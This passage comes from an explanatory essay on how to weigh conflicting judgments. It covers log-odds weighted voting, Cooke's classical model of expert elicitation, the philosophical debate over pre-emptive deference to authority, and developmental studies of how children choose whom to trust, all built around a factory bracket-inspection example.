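The same calculation is easier to extend when it is done in odds. The checker's odds of being right are 0.909/0.091, or 10 to 1, and the inspector's are 0.817/0.183, or about 4.5 to 1. Dividing the checker's odds by the inspector's gives about 2.2 to 1 in the checker's favour, which is 69% again.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplying and dividing into adding and subtracting. The *log-odds* of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and each source's vote gets a weight equal to the log-odds of its accuracy. With natural logarithms, the checker's weight is 2.30 and the inspector's 1.49. If *c* is her accuracy and *i* is his, then when she says "cracked" and he says "sound":

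log-odds of a crack = log(prior odds of a crack) + log(*c*/(1 − *c*)) − log(*i*/(1 − *i*))

With even prior odds, the first term is zero and the total is 0.81, which corresponds to a 69% chance of a crack. If three in four brackets of this type are sound, the prior odds favour the inspector's answer by 3 to 1, so the first term becomes −1.10 and the total falls to −0.29. The chance of a crack is then about 43%, so the manager should think the bracket is probably sound, even though the checker is more accurate than the inspector.

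Nitzan and Paroush published these weights for groups of any size in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). No rule does better, because the weighted vote always picks the answer that makes the observed pattern of votes more probable. A different rule could only differ by sometimes picking the less likely answer. Machine-learning researchers still rely on the result, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) does for yes/no questions.

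With two sources and even prior odds, the rule follows the more accurate one. The weights are more useful with more sources. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the best two gives the right answer 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. When the best two agree, their answer wins the weighted vote, and otherwise the majority of the other three decides it.

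In a group of three with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best member outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 0.65, a simple majority becomes the best rule. The best member's weight doesn't change, since each weight depends only on that person's accuracy.

A trainee who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If she independently sides with the inspector, their combined weight is 2.34 against the checker's 2.30, and the chance that the checker is right drops from 69% to 49%.

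### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that errors are independent and that each source is equally accurate on both answers. The second assumption fails for the inspector if, as supposed earlier, he passed 89% of the sound brackets and half of the cracked ones. A "pass" from him is then only about 1.8 times as likely for a sound bracket as for a cracked one, although his overall accuracy suggested 4.5 times. If the manager uses 1.8 and keeps the checker's 10 to 1 and the background odds of 3 to 1, the chance of a crack rises from 43% to 65%. The bracket is again more likely cracked than sound, so it is worth keeping separate error rates for each answer where the records allow it.

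The rule also requires a figure for each source's accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, studied what happens when these figures are only estimates. Raw scores work badly in the formula when records are short, because a source with five right answers out of five gets infinite weight and can overrule any number of sources with imperfect records.

Their remedy is to add imaginary cases to the record, *α* right and *β* wrong. After *k* right answers in *m* real cases, the weight is log((*α* + *k*)/(*β* + *m* − *k*)). With *α* = *β* = 1, the uniform prior used earlier, five out of five gives odds of 6 to 1. The checker's 19 out of 20 gives 20 to 2, or the 10 to 1 used for her earlier. Using her raw score of 95% against his 82% would have put her chance of being right in a conflict at 81% instead of 69%.

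Berend and Kontorovich compared the rules in simulated groups of five voters. When they drew the voters' accuracies at random from a uniform distribution, this adjusted weight did best at every record length, as the theory predicts. Raw log-odds needed about 60 cases per voter to outperform a much cruder rule that weights voters by how far their score exceeds one half. When they instead chose accuracies to make the cruder rule perform badly, raw log-odds needed about 13 cases.

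### Who is right when the two disagree

So far we have inferred who is right in a conflict from each person's overall accuracy, and that inference can be wrong. The table shows what would happen if both people judged the same 1,000 brackets. The first figure in each cell assumes that their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 17 brackets. The figure in parentheses assumes that they miss many of the same things, so both are wrong on 60.

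| | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector right | 743 (786) | 74 (31) |
| Inspector wrong | 166 (123) | 17 (60) |

Each person's accuracy is the same in both versions, but the checker is right in 80% of conflicts (123 of 154) when they share errors, compared with 69% (166 of 240) when their errors are independent. Sharing errors removes the same number of brackets from the conflicts where the checker is right as from those where the checker is wrong, which is a larger proportion of the smaller group. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because when the two agree, they are right 93% of the time if they share errors, compared with 98% if their errors are independent.

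Positive correlation therefore strengthens the case for the better source in a two-way conflict. It mostly causes errors when people count how many sources agree. If two deputies always repeat the inspector's verdict, treating all three as independent gives them a combined weight of 4.48 instead of the correct 1.49, which is enough to outweigh the checker's 2.30. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing such a group into blocs, working out how accurate each bloc is when it votes as one, and weighting the blocs.

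Errors can also be negatively correlated. Shapley and Grofman imagine three advisers, one of whom is certain to be wrong, while the other two are each right 90% of the time. Nobody knows which adviser is the wrong one. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. The best rule is therefore to follow a two-to-one majority but reject a unanimous verdict, and no system of weights can produce this rule.

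The direction of the conflict matters too. Suppose again that three brackets in four are sound and errors are independent. The checker is still right in 69% of all conflicts, but she is right in 43% of those where she says "cracked" and he says "sound", and in 87% of those where she says "sound" and he says "cracked". The manager should look at past conflicts that went the same way as today's.

Conflicts also tend to arise in hard cases. In the earlier breakdown, the checker got one of two difficult brackets right, so her estimated accuracy on them is 0.50, which carries a weight of zero. The inspector's 66 out of 100 gives him odds of about 1.9 to 1. If today's bracket is difficult, the manager should put her chance of being right at about 34%, not 69%.

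It is therefore better to count conflicts directly where possible, as the first factory did when its laboratory found the technician right in 31 of 40. With a uniform prior, her estimated chance of being right in a similar conflict is 32/42, or 76%, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 88%. That figure already reflects shared errors, unequal error rates and how common cracks were among the disputed brackets, so a manager who then multiplied it by the background odds would count those odds twice. Collecting it takes little work, because the laboratory only needs to cut open the disputed brackets. However, the 40 conflicts might include both brackets that only the technician called cracked and brackets that only the other source did, and it would be better to count the two kinds separately.

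### Where the appointment enters

The manager should use the imaginary starting cases to account for the inspector's appointment. Suppose appointed inspectors at similar plants have usually been right about 90% of the time, and the manager counts this as twenty cases, eighteen of them right. The table compares that starting point with a uniform prior that ignores the inspector's title. In both, the checker's odds are 10 to 1 and the background odds are even.

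| Inspector's own record | Chance the checker is right, ignoring his title | Chance the checker is right, counting his title |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 91% | 53% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 58% |
| 16 of 20 | 75% | 64% |
| 164 of 200 | 69% | 68% |

The title greatly affects the estimate for a new inspector but barely affects it for one with 200 checked verdicts. The title is still useful evidence about inspectors in general, but the manager now has much better evidence about this one. The manager could factor in the checker's training in the same way.

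Once the manager has used a long record, adding a bonus for the title would count the same evidence twice. Tripling the titleholder's odds out of respect for the office would lower the checker's probability of being right from 69% to 43%, the same drop that background odds of 3 to 1 produced, but without any new information about the brackets.

The log-odds rule treats the inspector's verdict as one more piece of evidence, which philosophers who favour full deference to authorities would dispute. The rule does not change his practical authority, since a weight of 1.49 does not affect who may sign the release form.

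### Adding the costs of error

Suppose the disputed bracket holds up a garden ornament and nobody will be hurt if it breaks. If the plant ships a cracked one, it has to send a replacement, which costs £20 more than catching the crack before shipping. If it scraps a sound one, it wastes £100 of machining.

With even background odds, the manager sides with the checker and puts the probability of a crack at 69%. Shipping then has an expected cost of 0.69 × £20, or about £14, and scrapping has an expected cost of 0.31 × £100, or about £31. The manager should think the bracket is probably cracked but still ship it, which is consistent with the inspector's "pass". Scrapping would make sense only if the odds of a crack were above 5 to 1, the ratio of the two costs. If a £5 test could settle the question before the bracket leaves, testing would be better than either.

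The costs change the threshold for acting, but not anyone's weight. Shapley and Grofman likewise argue that a group that dislikes frequent constitutional amendments should require a larger weighted majority to pass one, but still base each voter's weight on that voter's accuracy. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* extends the results on combining expert opinions to include the decision maker's preferences and biases. Keeping the costs separate from the weights lets other people check the manager's estimate without agreeing with the manager about how bad a late delivery would be.

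### Cooke's classical model

For decades, engineers and scientists have weighted experts by their records, usually on questions with numerical answers. The best-tested method is the "classical model" of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft. It has helped officials deal with nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how experts answer the study's main questions along with some *calibration questions* from their field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts do or will later. For each question, an expert typically gives a middle estimate, plus a low and a high value that should have the truth between them 90% of the time.

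The analyst then gives each expert two scores. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the true values fit the expert's stated ranges. If 7 of 10 true values fall outside ranges that should each miss only 10% of the time, the chance of doing that badly by luck is about nine in a million, so the expert scores close to zero. *Information* measures how narrow the ranges are, because a range as wide as zero to a billion can contain the true value and still be useless.

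Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their statistical accuracy and information scores, regardless of seniority. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined answer the best score. Statistical accuracy scores commonly vary by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores vary much less, so experts can't gain much by sounding more precise than they are.

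The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, which differs from adding log-odds. Averaging the endpoints of their ranges instead can produce a range that none of them believes. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both think very unlikely. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. Averaging their full distributions, with or without performance weights, gave a middle estimate close to 200.

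### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions each. Performance weights had a higher combined score (statistical accuracy times information) in all but one study, when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. In a dozen of the studies, performance weighting gave all the weight to the best expert.

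This test favours performance weights, because the analyst chose them to do well on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method would do on questions not used to set the weights, and whether its scores encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Cooke (2008) called the first issue the most important one Clemen raised. The ideal test would use the questions the studies were about, but their answers seldom become known, so both sides have had to set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest.

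Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights predicted better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable would still occur about a fifth of the time. Lin and Cheng repeated the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

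Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. He imagines one expert who gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another who gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, which lowers the combined forecast for tails to 32%. The test then scores that forecast on the removed tail. The same happens in reverse for heads. Over ten tosses, the combination looks about a hundred times worse than it did with no tosses removed.

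The example is correct but limited, because it assumes exactly five heads and five tails, so removing any toss leaves a majority of the opposite result. A score taken toss by toss isn't biased in this way when averaged over all possible results of ten tosses, because the removed toss is independent of the other nine. Cooke's model scores whole sets of answers, so this doesn't fully apply to it. Cooke's other objection is that removing a single question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more, so the test is scoring very unstable weights.

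The better of Cooke's two objections is that the weights are unstable, and later tests have held back several questions at a time. Cooke split 13 large studies in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

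These results are good, but there are reasons for caution. The model did better on its own score, and its advantage comes from narrower ranges. On statistical accuracy alone, equal weights did better in the 49 studies, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. With ten calibration questions, an 80% split leaves only two for the test. In a study of ice sheets, eight experts received weight under at least one split, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the weight, depending on the split. Cooke co-wrote both papers about his own method, although the data are public and others can reanalyse them.

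A result from Eggstaff and colleagues may be the most relevant for someone who only wants the most accurate single answer. On held-back questions, the performance-weighted middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time. Cooke and colleagues report that performance weighting gives a "65% reduction" in error compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates, but this figure comes from a ratio of 1.65 between the two errors, which is a reduction of about 39%. Averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights already reduces error by about 32%, so most of the gain comes from asking experts how uncertain they are.

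Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts' performance differs by more than luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Their conclusion that equal weighting can't be as good as performance weighting doesn't follow, because even if some experts are better, ten questions may be too few to identify them. Economists have often found that a simple average of forecasts does as well as one with estimated weights, largely for this reason.

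### A procedure for the manager

1. Write down the question so that both sources are answering the same one, and decide what would count as a correct answer.
2. Look for past conflicts of the same kind that someone has checked independently. If there are a few dozen, use the share that each source won and skip to step 5.
3. Otherwise, estimate each source's accuracy on cases of similar difficulty, with separate error rates for each answer if possible. Use the appointment only to choose the starting assumption.
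4. Add the log of the background odds and each source's weight, counting sources that copy each other as one.
5. Compare the resulting odds with the ratio of the costs of the two possible mistakes, and check whether a further test would be cheaper than either.
6. Record both verdicts and the estimate before finding out who was right.

If removing one or two past cases changes the answer, the records are too short to decide between the sources, and it is safer to weight them equally or pay for a test. The manager's own estimates should also prove well calibrated against later results.

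The manager can also check the accuracy figures without a laboratory by tracking how often the inspector and the checker disagree. If the inspector is right 81.7% of the time and the checker 90.9%, they must disagree on between about 9% and 27% of brackets, however their errors are correlated. If they start disagreeing on only 3%, at least one of the accuracy figures no longer holds, and the manager should find out whether either person has begun to copy the other.

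## Whether an authority's word should replace your other evidence

Some philosophers defend *pre-emption*, the view that when you know a source is better than you on a question, its word should replace your own reasons. They think the log-odds rule is wrong to treat such a source's verdict as something to be weighed. Their opponents defend the *total evidence view*, on which you weigh the authority's word together with whatever else you know.

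Suppose the shift manager has looked at a bracket and thinks it is sound, but someone much better at spotting cracks says it is cracked. The manager can ignore that first impression entirely or give it a little weight.

### From obeying to believing

Pre-emption began as a view about obedience. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting your will to someone else's. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if it helps the people under it do what they already have reason to do. His test, the *normal justification thesis*, is whether you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following the authority's directives than by relying on your own judgment.

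Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator which of them should pay for a fence, and she names one after hearing both sides. If that neighbour then weighs her ruling against the arguments she has already considered, the dispute starts again. Raz therefore holds that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it was meant to reflect, and that people should comply even when it is mistaken. This goes further than finality, which only concerns which decision officially stands.

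Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, points out that Raz excludes only the reasons *against* doing what the authority says. When the law forbids killing, for example, people can still refrain from killing because it is wrong.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the test and the replacement to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that for Zagzebski, someone is an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Zagzebski also allows a second test, whether the belief is more likely to survive your own careful reflection. The authority's belief then replaces your reasons on both sides of the question, which you still have but stop using to decide what to believe. Keren (2007), in *Epistemic Authority, Testimony and the Transmission of Knowledge*,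 similarly holds that trusting a speaker means treating her opinion as a reason that replaces your others in this way.

### The track record argument

The main argument for pre-emption comes from Raz, and Zagzebski applies it to belief:

1. On some range of questions, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you weigh her answer against your own, you will sometimes keep your own.
3. Where you adopt her answer, you make mistakes at her rate. Where you overrule her, you make mistakes at your own, higher rate.
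4. You will therefore be right most often if you never overrule her.

Suppose the authority is right on 80 of 100 brackets and the manager on 60, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 48 brackets and both wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 44, where the authority is right on 32 and the manager on 12. A manager who always defers gets 80 right. One who sticks to the first impression in a random quarter of the disagreements gains 3 correct answers and loses 8, for a total of 75. The loss is larger than the third step suggests, because a manager who is right 60% of the time overall is right in only 27% of the disagreements.

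Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which subjects guess whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, people tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, so they are right about 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

The argument shows that people shouldn't give their own opinion too much weight, not that they should give it none. Under the log-odds rule, the authority's opinion has a weight of 1.39 and the manager's 0.41, so the manager follows the authority in every disagreement and again gets 80 right. Lackey likewise argues that people in the experiment would do as well as the rats, without discarding their other reasons, if they gave the better source enough weight to outweigh those reasons every time.

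Weighing also helps the manager judge how confident to be. The authority is right in 86% of the cases where it agrees with the manager's impression and 73% of those where it disagrees. A manager who assumes 80% throughout has a Brier score of 0.160, compared with 0.156 for one who uses the separate rates. This small gain depends on the manager's impression containing information that the authority's verdict doesn't.

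Dormandy credits Keren with noticing that one can also suspend judgment in some of the disagreements. If the manager suspends judgment in all 44, mistakes fall from 20 to 8, but right answers also fall from 80 to 48. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a mistake is than having no answer.

Ignoring your own view may still make practical sense. Worsnip explains in *Deference to Experts* that an ideal reasoner could give their own view exactly the small weight it deserves, but real people are overconfident and tend to give it more, so full deference may be the best policy they can follow. Worsnip finds this most plausible for people who aren't competent to judge at all, such as someone without the training to read climate data. A manager who can't tell a crack from a scratch is in the same position.

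### Evidence the authority lacks

Raz assumes that you have no other relevant information. Lackey thinks you often do, and that you could be right more often than the authority by deferring except when you are certain the authority is wrong. Suppose the manager feels certain in 6 of the 44 disagreements and is right in 5 of those 6. Keeping those 6 answers and deferring on the rest gives 84 right answers, 4 more than the authority.

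Defenders of deference reply that if the manager can reliably identify the authority's mistakes, the authority isn't a better judge than the manager of those six brackets. Pre-emption would then apply only to the other 94. This reply makes the argument valid again but the rule less useful, because the manager has to consult evidence about particular brackets to find out where the rule applies.

Deference is harder to justify when the authority is still the better judge but hasn't seen some of the evidence. At the second plant, the inspector's records showed that about 11% of the brackets he passed were cracked, or odds of about 1 to 8. The manager then runs a dye test on a bracket the inspector has passed, and it shows a mark that is eight times as likely to appear on a cracked bracket as on a sound one. If that ratio also holds among brackets he has passed, the odds that this one is cracked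 are now about even, but a manager who simply defers to the inspector would still put the chance at 11%.

The philosopher Adam Elga calls a source like this a "guru". You should believe what the guru would believe if he also knew what you know. The manager can show the inspector the mark and ask again, but if the inspector has gone home, the manager has to estimate what he would say. An untrained manager might get this wrong, because marks that look alarming to a layperson can be harmless.

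If the inspector saw the mark before he passed the bracket, his verdict already reflects it. A manager who then multiplies the odds by eight counts the same evidence twice. Grundmann, who developed a new version of pre-emption with his colleague Constantin, bases his argument on mistakes of this kind.

### Why your own reasoning might stop counting

Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that if a layperson combines an expert's judgment with evidence the expert has already considered, the result will differ at least slightly from the expert's judgment. Because the expert has most likely responded to that evidence correctly, Grundmann concludes that the layperson's departure from the expert's judgment is most likely irrational.

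Grundmann thinks that an expert's verdict stops a layperson's own reasoning in the expert's field from counting as evidence, and he compares it to learning that a lamp is red. Someone who sees red-looking objects on a conveyor belt has a reason to think they are red. If a colleague then says that a red lamp is shining on them, their appearance is no longer a reason to think so. The objects may still be red, but looking at them is a bad way to find out. Philosophers call information like the colleague's an *undercutting defeater*.

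Grundmann sets three conditions. You must have no reason to think that you hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. The dye test fails the first condition if the inspector never saw the mark, so Grundmann would let the manager use it.

These conditions remove much of the disagreement with the total evidence view. Someone who weighs evidence properly also avoids counting it twice, and so gives no extra weight to a scratch the expert has already examined. Grundmann concedes in a footnote that weak evidence of someone's expertise only partly undercuts your reasoning. The two sides still disagree about cases where the expert's answer seems absurd.

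### The doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour

Zagzebski imagines a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. If the doctor's word replaces all the patient's reasons, the patient seems to have no reason left to object. Lackey also worries about cults and racist groups, whose members may sincerely judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing their leaders. If a pastor they trust says that women are morally inferior to men, pre-emption seems to make it rational for them to believe him.

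Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. A patient who is 99% sure that the doctor is a reliable guide and 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour has better reason to give up the first belief. You can satisfy the rule "if you regard someone as an authority, defer to them" by deferring or by no longer regarding them as an authority, and the rule doesn't determine which to do when both are hard to accept. Lackey objects that if you check what an authority says against your background knowledge to decide whether they still count as one, you are just weighing evidence.

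Grundmann rejects Zagzebski's reply for a different reason. He thinks reasons the expert has undercut have no weight, so laypeople can't use them against the expert. In his view, they can reject an absurd answer only on grounds from outside the expert's field. Suppose five friends share a restaurant bill of €242, and the one who is best at arithmetic says they owe €450 each. The others can reject this without trusting their own division, because a share can't be larger than the whole bill. Similarly, the patient can reason that if doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, everyone would have heard about it.

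Grundmann considers eight absurd judgments and finds outside reasons to reject most of them. He accepts that a patient in an isolated community, who knows nothing about what other doctors prescribe, might have to believe the doctor. He thinks this is tolerable because experts also say things that sound absurd but are true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the contestant's chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but in studies about 85% of people don't switch.

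This shows that an expert's answer seeming absurd to a layperson is often weak evidence against the expert, but not that it is never evidence. Grundmann's lamp analogy also seems to fail here. Objects under a red lamp look red whether or not they are, so looking harder doesn't help you tell whether they are red. But a doctor is far more likely to say "4,000 pills" after misreading a number than after reading it correctly. The absurdity of the prescription is therefore evidence of a slip, and the isolated patient should be able to use it.

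Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, develops the view into a general theory based on *higher-order defeat*, in which you learn about the quality of your reasoning rather than about the question itself. Grundmann also answers ten common challenges to pre-emption and argues that laypeople can still scrutinise experts rationally, though an expert's word may rule out laypeople using their own critical reasoning to form a belief.

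### What you lose by discarding your reasons

People may want more than accuracy from an expert. The philosopher Christoph Jäger considers understanding one of our main rational aims, and prefers an authority who helps you see why an answer is right. Lackey similarly thinks of experts as advisers. She describes a cancer specialist who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him, on a competent colleague's word, that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, but the specialist can't answer his questions about it.

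Grundmann replies that understanding can come later. You adopt the expert's answer, then practise reasoning your way to it without yet relying on your own reasoning. Once your reasoning regularly leads to the expert's answers, you have become an expert too. This seems right when you need the answer urgently. Lackey adds that good explanations help people choose between experts when they can't tell who is more reliable, but as Goldman warned, a polished speaker can be wrong.

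Dormandy objects to setting aside reasons that support what the authority says. Suppose you read about Bavarian gentians before a hike, and the botanist leading it agrees that the purple flowers in the meadow are gentians. Under Zagzebski's view, you should stop basing your belief on what you read and base it only on the botanist's word. If you later discover that she is a fraud, you will have had no good basis for your belief.

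Dormandy recommends *proper basing*, in which you keep every reason that supports the authority's belief and give no weight to reasons against it. One advantage is that an extra supporting reason can make a belief more stable even if it doesn't make it more probable. Similarly, if a poll of 100 voters finds 50 for "remain" and 40 for "leave", ten more "leave" voters would make it a tie, but ten more would barely change the same proportions in a poll of 100,000.

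She also claims that the supporting reasons can make an informed amateur more confident than the authority's word alone would. That is harder to reconcile with the claim that contrary reasons count for nothing. If a matching picture in a guidebook should make the hiker more confident, a picture that doesn't match should make the hiker at least slightly less confident. Dormandy answers that if contrary reasons still count for something, the other person isn't a full authority for you and deserves only partial deference, like a supervisor advising an advanced PhD student. Many real experts may then not be full authorities.

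### If you aren't sure who the authority is

So far, you have known who the better judge was. *Accuracy-first epistemology* evaluates beliefs only by how close their probabilities come to the truth, and it offers a way to handle doubt about this. If you were certain that someone was the better judge, and you had no evidence they lacked, you should adopt their probability as your own. If you aren't certain, you should average their probability and yours, with the weight on theirs equal to the chance that they are the better judge:

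new probability = P(they are better) × their probability + P(they are not) × your probability

Suppose the manager puts the chance of a crack at 30% and the technician puts it at 90%. If the manager is 70% sure that the technician is the better judge, the weighted estimate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%, or 72%. At 99% sure it is 89.4%, and at complete certainty it is 90%. Full deference is therefore partial deference taken to its limit. People are almost never completely certain that someone else is the better judge, so their own opinion almost always keeps some influence. This favours the total evidence view in principle, although a layperson consulting a well-qualified specialist should end up very close to the specialist's opinion.

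This average can differ a lot from the log-odds rule's answer. If two equally good judges each put the chance of a crack at 80%, averaging leaves it at 80%. If the background odds are even, the log-odds rule multiplies 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging suits judges who have seen the same evidence, because the second opinion then adds little, while the log-odds rule suits judges whose evidence is independent, as it might be if one used a hand lens and the other an X-ray.

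### When the appointed source has the worse record

Arguments for pre-emption in belief apply to sources that have earned authority by being reliable, not to those merely appointed. Worsnip similarly distinguishes experts by *status* from experts by *reliability*, and tentatively suggests treating people with the status as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable. At the first factory, the inspector was right about 9 of 40 disputed brackets, which is a strong reason to think him unreliable, at least when he disagrees with the technician.

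His practical authority is a separate matter. Under Raz's test, his appointment alone doesn't make his directives binding, but staff may still act better by following them, because having one person decide prevents an argument over every bracket. This gives staff a reason to respect his decision to release a bracket, whatever they believe about it.

In matters of belief, pre-emption supports deferring to the better judge, whatever their job title. At the second plant, the checker is right more often than the inspector, so she shouldn't replace her own reasons with his verdict. If anyone should defer, the inspector should defer to the checker, but only after both have recorded their own verdicts, so that the manager still gets two opinions.

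The manager's position is harder because the two sources disagree and both are better judges than the manager, which makes both authorities by Zagzebski's test. Lackey objects that the manager can't resolve this conflict through pre-emption, because the manager can't believe both sources, and choosing the better-supported one means weighing evidence. A defender can answer that the manager should defer to the best judge available, the checker.

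That works only if her stated probability already accounts for the inspector's disagreement. If the manager defers to her and uses her overall accuracy of 91% for each conflict, instead of the 69% calculated earlier, the expected Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Using 69% gives 0.21. So before deferring, the manager should tell her that the inspector passed the bracket and ask how sure she is now.

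Worsnip reports an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer for suspending judgment, which applies if the manager has no idea which of the two is better. Huemer argues that a layperson who trusts their own answer is being even more presumptuous when experts can't settle the question. If the two seem equally reliable on both cracked and sound brackets, their verdicts cancel out, and suspending judgment means going back to the background odds. Where three brackets in four are sound, the manager should put the chance of a crack at 25%, not 50%.

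## How children choose between accuracy and authority

For about twenty years, psychologists have been giving children, most of them between three and six, a version of the imaginary shift manager's problem. These children depend on other people for much of what they know, from the names of things to the shape of the Earth, and sometimes two people tell them different things. When a child prefers one informant to another because of a cue such as past accuracy or status, psychologists call it *selective trust*.

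### The standard experiment

Most of the studies use a version of the procedure in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007). The child watches short films, and an experimenter pauses them to ask questions.

1. A man puts a familiar object on a table in front of two women in different-coloured shirts and asks each of them what it is. One gives the right name. The other gives a wrong one, such as "plate" for a brush.
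2. The experimenter repeats both names and asks the child what the object is. After four objects, each woman has a record of four answers.
3. The experimenter asks which woman was "not very good" at answering.
4. The child sees a photograph of something unfamiliar, such as a rubber squeegee, and says which woman they would like to ask about it.
5. The women give it different made-up names, such as "toma" and "gobi", and the child says which one they think is right. Steps 4 and 5 are the same for three more unfamiliar objects.

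Because the names are invented, the child can judge only by the women's records. The researchers swap the women's roles for half of the children, so a general preference for one woman can't explain the result. A child who guessed would side with the more accurate woman half the time.

In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) report three experiments with 119 children. When one speaker had been right and the other wrong, 4-year-olds expected the accurate one to be right again, chose to ask her and accepted the names she gave, but 3-year-olds did not. Both ages preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing them. In the third experiment, children extended their trust to nonverbal information.

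Koenig and Harris suggested that 3-year-olds struggle with inaccurate speakers because they don't yet understand that people can have false beliefs. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by showing children a crayon box with candles inside and asking what someone who hadn't opened it would expect to find. After controlling for age, they found that children's answers didn't predict their choices between informants. Eighteen children got every false-belief question wrong but still did better than chance at identifying and trusting the accurate informant in two of the three versions of the task. But the crayon-box questions were hard even for the 4-year-olds, so they may have been a poor measure of children's understanding.

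### How children keep score

Pasquini and colleagues also varied the two women's records. The table shows how often children accepted the name given by the more accurate woman. Two experiments included the three-to-none contrast, so that row has two figures for each age. The last column gives the result of the log-odds rule with a uniform prior, assuming one of the two names is right.

| Right answers out of four | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds | Chance the more accurate woman is right |
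|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 67% | 88% | 96% |
| 4 against 1 | 68% | 80% | 91% |
| 3 against 0 | 50%, 55% | 80%, 69% | 91% |
| 3 against 1 | 51% | 62% | 80% |

The 4-year-olds' preference for the more accurate woman was strongest where her advantage was largest and weakest where it was smallest. A child who only wanted to be right should choose her every time in every row. The 4-year-olds instead behaved a little like the people who guess "green" 75% of the time when the light is green 75% of the time.

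The 3-year-olds favoured the more accurate woman only if she had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues infer that 3-year-olds sort people into those who have made a mistake and those who haven't, so that three right answers out of four are no better than none. Some children objected to being asked which woman was "not very good" because they thought neither was. When the researchers reworded that question, 3-year-olds did better than chance at judging the two women in the three-to-one contrast, though they then trusted both equally. This result doesn't fit the inference, and the paper has no explanation for it.

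The 4-year-olds might have been using two simple rules: trust people who are always right, and distrust people who are always wrong. The researchers added the three-to-one contrast because neither rule applies to it. In that contrast, the 4-year-olds accepted the more accurate woman's names 62% of the time, which is above chance, but chose to ask her only 53% of the time, which is not. This is weak evidence that they were keeping count.

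It is also unclear what the children were counting. A child who counts only mistakes will treat someone with four right out of eight the same as someone with none right out of four, because both made four mistakes, while a child who tracks proportions will prefer the first. Pasquini and colleagues proposed this comparison as a future test. The difference matters more for long records than for the short ones in these films. The inspector at the second plant made 36 mistakes in 200 brackets, and a checker with four right out of five made one. Anyone counting mistakes would pick the checker, although the earlier estimates put the inspector's accuracy at 0.82 and the checker's at 0.71.

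In a separate 2009 study of memory, Corriveau and Harris found that 3- and 4-year-olds still preferred the accurate informant up to a week later, even if nobody had asked them which informant was right. That makes it less likely that they had thought the wrong names were a game.

### When a familiar teacher is wrong

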